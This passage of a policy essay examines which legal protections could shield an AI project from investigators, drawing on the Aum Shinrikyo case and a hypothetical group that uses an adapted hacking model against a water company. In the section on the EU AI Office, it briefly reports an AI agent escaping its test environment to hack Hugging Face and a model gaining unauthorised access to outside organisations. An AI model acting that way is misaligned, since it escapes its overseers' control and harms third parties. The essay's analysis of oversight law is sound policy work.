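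Congress thought this left the press too exposed, and in 1980 it passed the Privacy Protection Act. The act generally bars officers from searching for material that someone is preparing to publish, unless they suspect that person of the crime in question or need the material at once to prevent death or serious injury. In 1990, Secret Service agents investigating computer hacking searched Steve Jackson Games, a Texas publisher that was not a suspect, and took computers holding the draft of a game book. A federal judge later awarded the company damages. An AI laboratory that publishes research might be able to invoke the act if detectives were investigating one of its customers, but probably not if they suspected the laboratory itself.

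The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects expression but allows proportionate limits on it, and the AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

### Laws that make developers publish information

In the United States a similar duty is open to a constitutional challenge, because a law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a judge might apply:

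- **Strict scrutiny.** The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- **The *Central Hudson* test.** This covers commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test.** The law may require purely factual and uncontroversial statements if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

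In early 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of one that is easier for the state to meet, and he thought xAI might win later. xAI appealed.

Two other AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, could be harder to defend. SB 53 makes frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. The appeals court that received xAI's case had already blocked a California law requiring online businesses to report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law made them "opine on" those risks. A report on catastrophic risk also requires judgement. But the court had upheld a requirement to warn about radiation from mobile phones. Sokhansanj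 and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and to connect them to the product people are buying.

All these disputes are about orders to disclose information to the public. A prosecutor who subpoenas a company's existing test results does not require it to publish anything, so a victory for xAI would probably leave the subpoena power intact. An official who read that a court had struck down an AI transparency law could easily miss this difference.

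### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and whose owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Training methods, test results and weights can qualify. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and an EU directive from the same year let the owner sue people who steal or leak such information.

Neither law lets a company turn away officers with a warrant. The American act does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by a government body, and it protects employees who report a suspected crime to an official in confidence. The EU directive does not change the rules that require companies to disclose information to the authorities. A company also cannot avoid a subpoena just by calling the information secret, since trade secrets have no absolute privilege, as the US Supreme Court observed in 1979. A judge can still refuse a demand that is too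 broad or limit who may see the documents.

The AI Act deals with the problem by requiring officials to protect any trade secrets they learn. The European Commission can request documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself, if necessary through access to the source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The act allowed such fines only from August 2026, so the Commission and the courts have yet to work out how far these powers extend, particularly over a model that a developer uses internally but has not put on the market.

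### What Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment

A company has far more control over its secrets when it lets outsiders in voluntarily. Between August and October 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, unusually wide access to its internal data so that METR could find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

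METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster.

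The redacted material included forecasts, estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can still see METR's analysis of benchmark scores, which gives a rate 1.9 times the earlier one. But other methods of analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. A reader with only these figures could reasonably think the acceleration was small. To be more confident of a doubling, the reader has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the study and wished it had redacted less, but thought the redactions were acceptable if METR could not have published without them.

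The agreement did not stop METR from criticising the company. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. However, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

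A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full text. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He agreed there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December.

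Anthropic's reason is plausible. A rival that learned how to speed up its research might well do so, and people who worry about the pace of AI development should not want that. The reason also suits the company commercially. Byrne's reply is hard to answer in principle, since tax offices and competition authorities handle business secrets every day, but a company might still doubt that a committee of politicians could keep its secrets.

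Neither side cited a law that forbade disclosure, and nobody alleged a crime that might have justified a warrant. METR had agreed to the redactions in return for access, and Byrne had only made a request. The episode therefore provides very little evidence about what Anthropic could withhold from an authority with the legal power to demand the same documents.

### Corporate form and location abroad

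Incorporation protects shareholders from a company's debts but gives the company little protection from investigators. American companies have had no right to silence since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court held that an employee must hand over company records even if they incriminate him. In the EU, a company need not admit to breaking competition law, but it must produce its documents. A developer gets no more protection by being a charity or a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

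People can use a company to hide their role in a project, as Aum did when it bought chemicals through a front. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened ownership registers to the general public, though the authorities kept their access. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a new duty to report their real owners, so an American detective may need a subpoena to find out who owns a company that has rented a large amount of computing power.

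National borders are a much more serious obstacle. Police cannot enter a building in another country without that country's consent, even with a warrant from a domestic court. They can ask for help under a treaty, but this often takes months. If Japanese detectives had heard about the sarin tests at Aum's sheep station in 1993, they would have had to rely on the Australian police to investigate.

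Authorities can obtain a company's documents more easily than they can enter its buildings. A company with an office in the United States generally has to produce records it controls, even if it stores them abroad. In 2016 an appeals court held that an American warrant did not cover emails on a Microsoft server in Ireland, but in 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud providers to hand over data they control wherever it is. It is less clear how the act applies to a developer that keeps its own weights on its own foreign servers. Since August 2026, EU rules have let judicial authorities in one member state directly order a service provider in another to produce data. The AI Act also applies to foreign developers who put a model on the EU market, and most of those who make general-purpose models must appoint a representative there.

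The Commons committee can order people in Britain to produce papers, although the House has few practical means of punishing a refusal. In 2018 parliamentary officials made an American businessman hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, which they could do only because he was visiting London.

### Governments that depend on the developer

Officials who rely on a developer for defence systems, public services or advice about AI have a reason to avoid confronting it, and the law often lets them, although no statute protects a company on the grounds that the government needs it.

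In 2006 the head of Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into the arms manufacturer BAE Systems' dealings with Saudi Arabia, after the Saudis threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled in 2008 that he had acted lawfully in giving weight to the danger to British lives. It did not hold that he had been obliged to stop. In the terms used for Aum, this was self-restraint, and the judges accepted that he had a good reason for it.

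Under their guidelines, US federal prosecutors should also consider the harm that charging a company could do to employees, customers and others who did nothing wrong. This may affect whether they bring charges, but it does not prevent them from investigating.

Military secrecy can prevent some officials from inspecting an AI project. The AI Act does not cover systems that a developer supplies exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and an inspector without a security clearance cannot read classified files. In American courts, the government can also keep out evidence that would reveal state secrets, but this right belongs to the government, so a developer cannot use it to refuse the government's own investigators.

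White also wrote in her letter that Anthropic greatly valued its partnership with the UK government, including its work with the AI Security Institute, the government's AI model testing body. The government's dependence on Anthropic for this work did not make Byrne's committee back down. But the committee does not run the institute, and a minister who needed Anthropic's continued help with testing might have been more hesitant.

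### Which protections are legal bars

The table applies the question asked about Aum to each protection, assuming that the authority has the evidence it would need against any other suspect.

| Protection | What it bars | What investigators can still obtain | Unsettled in 2026 | Legal bar or self-restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Some routine tax inquiries; some federal rules that burden worship | Premises and records, by warrant or subpoena | Whether training a model can be worship | Bar for some supervision; otherwise self-restraint |
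| Speech: code, weights and outputs | Some bans on publishing; some searches of publishers who are not suspects | Evidence held by a suspect | Whether weights and outputs are speech | Mostly self-restraint for searches; possibly a bar for bans |
| Speech: duty to publish | Laws that demand more than a court will allow | Existing documents, by subpoena | Which test applies to AI laws | Possible bar for the publication law only |
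| Trade secrecy | Leaks, theft and overly broad demands | Secrets, under rules on confidentiality | The Commission's reach over internal models | Self-restraint |
| Terms of voluntary access | Publication by the evaluator | Anything an authority has power to demand | Whether Anthropic will show the committee the report | Self-restraint where such a power exists |
| Corporate form | Usually, claims on shareholders for company debts | Company records and premises | How easily police can identify owners | Self-restraint |
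| Location abroad | Entry without the host country's consent | Records controlled by a company at home | Weights on a developer's own foreign servers | Bar for a search; partial for records |
| State reliance | Some inspections of military work | The same as for any company | How far officials may weigh national security | Mostly self-restraint |

The largest gap may be in criminal law. A warrant requires a suspected crime, and no US federal statute makes it a crime simply to train or possess a dangerous model. The EU AI Act punishes developers of general-purpose models with fines, not prison. Japanese detectives had the same difficulty with sarin, though they could have fallen back on the charge of preparing for murder. An American prosecutor could similarly use laws against fraud, hacking or conspiracy. But someone who is merely reckless with a powerful model may have committed no offence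 that would justify a search, and in that case an official would be failing to act for lack of legal grounds, not out of self-restraint.

### What the protections are for

Most of these rules exist because officials once used their powers badly. Aum's lawyers could point to the government's destruction of Omoto, and American courts began protecting membership lists in the 1950s after Alabama demanded one from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had good reason to fear reprisals. A small AI church could easily attract the same hostility, because its doctrine would sound strange and it would have few defenders if a frightened legislature acted against it. Barthold sees the alarm about AI as the latest of many panics over new means of communication. Even someone who thinks the danger is real should want a judge to check whether the police have picked the right target, since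 the Nagano police spent months pursuing Yoshiyuki Kono, who was innocent.

Secrecy can also make AI safer. A developer that had to publish its weights or best training methods would make them available to criminals and hostile states as well as to regulators. Officials who see such secrets have to protect them too, because each extra copy could be stolen.

Officials may remember these protections as wider than they are. In the First Choice decision, a religious group won only the right to argue its case in federal court, but people could easily summarize it as "The Supreme Court protected a religious group from a subpoena." Similarly, someone who hears that code is speech may conclude that police cannot seize a computer. Senior Japanese officers described a similar mistake when they called religion a taboo for investigators.

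Officials would be right to worry that these protections can cause delay. New Jersey sent First Choice its subpoena in November 2023, and almost two and a half years later the courts had settled only that a federal judge could hear the group's objection. An AI project with good lawyers could probably hold up a demand for its records for just as long. A search warrant avoids most of this delay, because a judge approves it before the suspect knows about it, and the suspect usually can't challenge it until after the search.

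## Enforcing the law against a protected AI project

Few of these protections would stop officials from investigating a serious crime, but officials would still have to choose the right legal power and use it at the right time. A hypothetical case illustrates these choices.

### The Inheritance Society

The Inheritance Society teaches that artificial minds should replace human beings and that people should help them do it. It has 60 members and $200 million from one donor, and it sells nothing. It is registered as a religious non-profit in California, owns a house in New York State and has a small office in Dublin. It rents servers from an American company and keeps some of its own machines in a country outside the EU that is slow to answer American requests for evidence.

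In February 2027 an engineer leaves the Society and writes to California's Office of Emergency Services, which takes reports of dangerous AI incidents. She says the leaders downloaded a free model, trained it further to break into computer networks, and in January used it to enter the control system of a water company in New York State. She also says they plan to release the model on the internet by summer because they believe it has a right to be free. She has a screenshot showing the water company's network address, and an invoice for servers made out to a company whose name doesn't mention the Society.

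Members are free to believe all this and publish essays about it. But accessing the water company's computers without permission is a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a religious motive is no defence.

| Decision | Responsible body | Evidence needed | Likely mistake | Aum event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the complaint? | Office of Emergency Services | A checkable claim that someone committed a crime | Closing the file because AI law does not cover the Society | Tokyo officials heard parents' complaints during certification |
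| Open an investigation? | FBI | Facts suggesting an intrusion | Treating it as a quarrel inside a church | Kanagawa police treated the Sakamoto case as a disappearance |
| Is the engineer right? | FBI | Water company's logs, rental records | Believing or dismissing her without checking | Okazaki's letter and retraction |
| Who leads? | Justice Department | A list of what each authority holds | Waiting for a crime on one's own territory | The MPD stayed out until the Kariya abduction |
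| Which power comes first? | Prosecutors, with regulators | Whether the model is ready to release | Sending a demand that warns the group | Aum destroyed sarin after the Yomiuri report |
| Search now? | Prosecutors apply, judges decide | Probable cause for each place | Waiting for proof that only a search can supply | The meeting of 15 December 1994 |
| What follows the search? | Judges | What the search found | Punishing members who did nothing | Towns refused to register Aum members as residents |

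### The former member's report

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers, but says only that it "may" review reports from the public. New York's and Illinois's laws make the same distinction. Officials therefore don't have to review the engineer's report, even though the Society is very unlikely to report itself.

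An official who did read the report could close the file for a valid legal reason. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody at the water company was hurt. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but this model did what its developers wanted. The official should still send the report to the FBI the same day, because it alleges a crime whether or not SB 53 applies.

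The engineer may also have less protection than she expects. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only trained models might not qualify. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, and a religious group may rely on unpaid volunteers, who might not count as employees either. Older California law more broadly protects employees who report lawbreaking to the government. Federal law also makes it a crime to retaliate against anyone for giving officers truthful information about a federal offence, which would cover her even if she had been a volunteer.

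### Checking the allegation

Justice Department guidelines forbid the FBI to investigate people solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. The agents should therefore open the case because of the intrusion, not the doctrine. They can use the doctrine later as evidence of motive, as Japanese prosecutors did with *poa*.

The engineer might be lying, perhaps because she left after a quarrel or carried out the intrusion herself. Agents can ask the water company for its January logs and check whether an entry matches the time and address in the screenshot. The lack of a match would be only weak evidence against her, since intruders often delete logs. Agents can also tell the American rental company to preserve its records for 90 days without going to a judge. They can then obtain customer details by subpoena and stored files by warrant. A court can order the company not to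 tell its customer.

If the logs show that the intruder came from a server the Society was renting that night, two records from organisations with no stake in the dispute support her story. Agents should still ask who else could use the account. The Nagano police kept changing their theory to fit Yoshiyuki Kono, and an agent who has already decided that the Society is guilty could make the same mistake.

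The FBI can work in both California and New York, so state borders are less of an obstacle than prefectural borders were in Japan. But investigators could still miss incident reports, because neither state's AI office has to share them with other agencies. New York's can share them "at their discretion", and California's can do so after considering trade secrets and security. The lead investigator should therefore ask every regulator what information it has.

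If the engineer had instead reported only the training and the planned release, prosecutors would need evidence that the leaders had agreed to commit a crime, such as using the model to break into other people's computers, and that someone had taken a step towards it. If she had heard only sermons about machine freedom, agents would probably have no grounds for a search.

### What the new state laws would reach

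California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the first threshold. Assume a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40 per cent of that speed in practice and costs $2 an hour to rent:

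- One chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day.
- Reaching 10^26 takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days.
- The rent comes to roughly $140 million.

The Society could afford this, but it adapted a model that somebody else had trained, which was much cheaper. California and New York count the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so their laws probably do not cover it. Illinois's wording is less explicit on this point.

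A group that did train a model from scratch would have some duties even with little revenue. In California, it would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours, and Illinois sets the same limit. But all three laws provide fines for failing to report only if the developer is large, so a small frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

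The revenue test may be harder to escape than it looks. The acts don't specify whether donations count as revenue. If the donor controls both the Society and a company with large sales, the company's revenue counts too. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert, which should make it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a training run among several small companies.

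Illinois goes furthest on inspection. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The state receives a redacted copy of the auditor's report, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary of the act as signed in July 2026 by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor would have the kind of access that Aum's supervisor lacked. But the audit checks whether a company has followed the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure and does not search for crimes, and the Society would not have to commission an audit.

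Large developers must also file statements naming their main owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. In Illinois the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. That may be enough to make a company file if it wants to do business openly, but it would hardly deter a group planning to release a dangerous model.

California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From January 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year. But lowering the compute threshold would subject more harmless researchers to the law and still might not catch a group that adapts a free model.

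### The European and federal regulators

The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk, so extra duties apply. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally counts as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, and the Society used far less.

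The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models, impose fines, require changes to a model, and have a model restricted or withdrawn, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the Office's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. National authorities deal with most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

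The AI Office prefers to start with dialogue. In its published answers to developers, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. The AI Office has also used its formal powers, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the requests concerned two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient.

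Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents. The outcome matters for the Society because the act mainly regulates models that a provider places on the EU market. Having a small office in Dublin doesn't count as placing a model on the market, so a group that used its model only internally might have no obligations to the AI Office. If the group posted the model online for Europeans to download, the AI Office would have much stronger grounds to act, but it could not recall the copies people had already made.

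In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate companies of any size for unfair or deceptive business practices. It can order a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify. But the FTC generally has no authority over genuine non-profits, and the Society sells nothing. The FTC might have authority over the Society's front company if that company did business with the public.

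| Power | Adapts a free model | Trains above 10^26, low revenue | Works in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not covered | Must report incidents; no fine for silence | Depends on an insider |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not covered | Same, if the model has a link to New York | Depends on an insider |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Unclear | Must report incidents; no audit or fine | Depends on an insider |
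| EU AI Act | Usually not, if the changes are small | Covered if it places the model on the EU market | Little hold over purely internal use |
| FTC demand | Possible for a business | Possible for a business | Possible, but alerts the group |
| Criminal warrant | Available with evidence of a crime | Available with evidence of a crime | Available, and the group need not know beforehand |

The new AI laws would therefore do very little about the Society. They suit companies that have customers, lawyers and a reputation to lose. The engineer's evidence is useful mainly because of a 1986 computer crime statute.

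### Speed, secrecy and simultaneous searches

The Aum case suggests that both inaction and visible enforcement can make an attack more likely. A group that gets away with one crime may feel safe committing a worse one, which is a reason for officials to act early and visibly. But a group that expects a search may use its weapon before police can seize it, which is a reason to keep an investigation hidden.

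The better choice depends largely on what the group already has. If the Society had just begun training with stolen passwords, a prompt and public prosecution would probably be best. Members would learn that the police were paying attention, and they would have nothing dangerous to release in response. Once the model works, a visible half-measure could be worse than doing nothing for another week, because members could respond by releasing it.

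Most regulatory powers, including compliance dialogues, information requests and FTC demands, alert the target to officials' interest and often reveal what they suspect. An established company will probably respond by calling its lawyers, but the Society might upload the model. In this case the FBI should ask regulators to hold back their letters until the search, and tell only officials who need to know. It should also consider whether anyone in the agencies or at the rental company sympathises with the Society, since Aum had followers in the MPD.

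The Society could act much faster than Aum. Asahara approved the subway attack about two days before it happened, and his followers had to make the sarin and carry it to Tokyo. A model with a trillion one-byte numbers takes up a terabyte, which somebody could upload in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. Agents therefore need to reach the keyboards almost as soon as members learn of the search.

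Agents should still check the engineer's story before they search. They can ask for logs and preserve records on the first day, because both steps are quick and do little harm if she is wrong. Once they have good corroboration, they should search within days. If prosecutors choose to wait, they should set a date to reconsider and move it up if anything changes, such as a newspaper reporter asking questions.

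The most important searches are of places from which someone could release the model, and these should happen at the same moment. The places include the rented servers and, if members there have the passwords, the New York house. Federal judges can approve warrants for both, but Irish police would need Irish authority to search the Dublin office. That search can wait if the office holds only account books. The NPA probably missed an earlier chance to search the sarin plant because it insisted on searching every Aum site together.

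The machines in the uncooperative country are the hardest part. Prosecutors could ask that government for help on the day, but an early request might leak and a late one might go unanswered. If they can't get help, they will probably have to go ahead anyway and try to arrest the people who control those machines.

The FBI could meanwhile give water companies a technical warning about the method of intrusion without mentioning the Society. Japanese officials could have warned hospitals about nerve agents in much the same way.

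Agents should bring someone who can recognise an AI model and tell whether anyone has copied it. They should disconnect the machines from the internet but keep them running where possible, because switching them off may lock encrypted files. Judges can then decide who must stay off computers while awaiting trial, whether the government may keep the equipment, and what it must return to members who had no part in the intrusion.

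### Where the comparison with Aum fails

Sarin has almost no lawful use outside tightly controlled research, so a trace of it near a religious compound was strong evidence of a crime. Chips and training runs are much weaker evidence because ordinary businesses use them. A church that rents 500 chips might be using them to translate scripture. In the Society's case, the closest equivalent to the soil result is the log of the intrusion. But a security firm may have permission to break into a client's network, so agents still have to ask the water company whether it agreed to a test.

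A larger difference is that an AI model can be copied. Seizing Aum's sarin and its ingredients would have removed much of the danger, at least for a while, but agents who seize every server at the Society's house can't be sure that nobody has a copy of the model in another country. This weakens the case for using a search to disarm a group, though agents might still stop further training, arrest the people responsible and find out who has copies. It also makes it more important to act before the model is finished.

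A copied model still needs computers to run on, and large models need expensive ones. If police alert companies that rent out computers, the Society's remaining members may find it hard to get enough computing power under their own names. They could use a front company, as Aum did to buy chemicals. In one respect AI is easier to investigate than sarin, because rental companies keep records of who used which machines and when, whereas Aum made its sarin in its own building.

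The motives also differ. Aum's leaders wanted to kill people, while many of the dangers that people fear from AI would come from developers who mean no harm but are careless or in a hurry. Such companies may respond well to an audit or a fine. Secret inquiries and sudden searches, the methods suited to the Society, would be a poor way to deal with most AI companies.

### How often extreme belief leads to violence

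Very few groups with alarming doctrines turn violent. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 about intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, and readers argued with him. Officials have still hoped to identify dangerous groups by what they say. *Globally Aum* (Reader 2012) describes a US-funded project in which researchers analysed Asahara's sermons to find a way to identify violent intentions in leaders' words.

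A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is so hard. Suppose there are 10,000 groups with extreme beliefs and 10 of them will attempt mass violence. Suppose also that a test of their writings picks out 90 per cent of the violent groups and wrongly picks out 5 per cent of the peaceful ones. The chance that a group picked out by the test is violent is:

violent groups picked out ÷ all groups picked out = 9 ÷ (9 + 499.5) = about 1.8%

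The test seems accurate, but more than 98 per cent of the groups it flags are peaceful, because peaceful groups are so much more common. If police searched every group it flagged, they would search about 500 peaceful ones.

Suppose detectives also look for solid evidence of a serious crime, such as an abduction or a break-in at a water company. Among the groups that the test picked out, they find it in 80 per cent of the violent ones and 0.5 per cent of the peaceful ones.

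| Stage (invented numbers) | Violent groups | Peaceful groups | Share that are violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups with extreme beliefs | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Picked out by their writings | 9 | 499.5 | 1.8% |
| Serious criminal evidence as well | 7.2 | 2.5 | 74% |

Evidence of conduct does the most to separate violent groups from peaceful ones, but only if the evidence is good. If detectives accepted rumours and found something against 5 per cent of the peaceful groups instead of 0.5 per cent, about 25 peaceful groups would remain, and the share of remaining groups that are violent would fall to 22 per cent. Requiring evidence of a crime also means missing almost three of the ten violent groups.

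A judge considering a warrant has to decide whether the Society's premises probably contain evidence of the intrusion, and doesn't have to predict whether the Society will attempt mass violence. If the logs match, the answer is the same whether the group is one of the seven violent ones or one of the two or three nonviolent ones.

### The objection that Aum was unusual

Aum had a billion dollars, trained chemists and a leader whose followers would kill on his orders. Hardly any other private group has used nerve agents on the public, so officials who plan for another group like Aum may be preparing for something that almost never happens.

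Reader describes how American officials came to expect terrorists to use chemical and biological weapons after 1995. Between 1998 and 2001, the government spent billions of dollars on protection against them. A few specialists objected at the time, including David Rapoport, who thought the new emphasis was a wasteful mistake and wanted planning to stay focused on conventional weapons. Then, on 11 September 2001, terrorists killed almost 3,000 people by hijacking airliners. Reader thinks it would be an overstatement to say that Aum directly contributed to the success of those attacks, but he accepts that the group had shaped what the agencies were looking for. He adds that the agencies were right to expect religious groups willing to kill indiscriminately.

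AI regulators could make a similar mistake by concentrating on strange sects. Both incidents that the EU's AI Office asked about came from leading companies. Those companies also have far more computing power than a group like the Society, so a sensible regulator would spend most of its time on them.

The objection has less force against the procedural lessons. Someone should read complaints from former members, agencies should share evidence and police should check a suspect's innocent explanation even if officials don't expect another nerve gas attack, because these habits are just as useful against fraud or abduction.

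### Safeguards against excessive powers

People have also used Aum to justify measures that went too far, such as detaining followers over trivial offences and refusing to register them as residents. After an AI disaster, a frightened legislature could treat believers in machine succession the same way. Lawyers who opposed Aum for years drew the more modest lesson that Japan should have enforced its existing laws against religious groups as firmly as against anyone else. That lesson applies well to the Society because the intrusion is already a crime.

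The first protection for its members is the warrant. A judge should see the evidence both for and against the engineer's story, and the warrant should name the places agents may search and the kinds of files they may take. Membership lists, donors' names and private religious conversations may be on the same drives as the model, so a separate team can sort the files and pass on only what the warrant covers. A court order that keeps the inquiry secret should have an end date, so that the people affected eventually find out and can complain.

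The warrant requirement needs a narrow exception for emergencies. American police may enter without a warrant when they reasonably believe that waiting would lead to serious injury or the destruction of evidence. If the engineer called to say that members were about to use the model to attack the water company's controls, agents might be able to enter immediately. A judge could review that decision afterwards and exclude the evidence if the emergency wasn't real.

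New powers should depend on what a group has done. Japan's 1999 surveillance law partly meets this standard because it requires a past mass murder, but such a rule would apply too late to an AI group planning its first attack. A legislature could choose an earlier trigger, such as a conviction for a serious computer crime, and allow inspections for a limited period. It should not authorize inspections on the grounds that members hope machines will replace humans, or exempt a group that calls its computers sacred.

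Someone outside the police should also review the case later, even if the search found nothing. The reviewer would need the agencies' records as well as the trial evidence, and the power to recommend compensation. Japan never held an inquiry of this kind into Aum. The review should answer the questions of the people affected. These might be members of the Society who turned out to be innocent and want to know why agents suspected them, or, if the Society released the model before anyone arrived, the water company's customers, who would want to know how long the engineer's report went unread.
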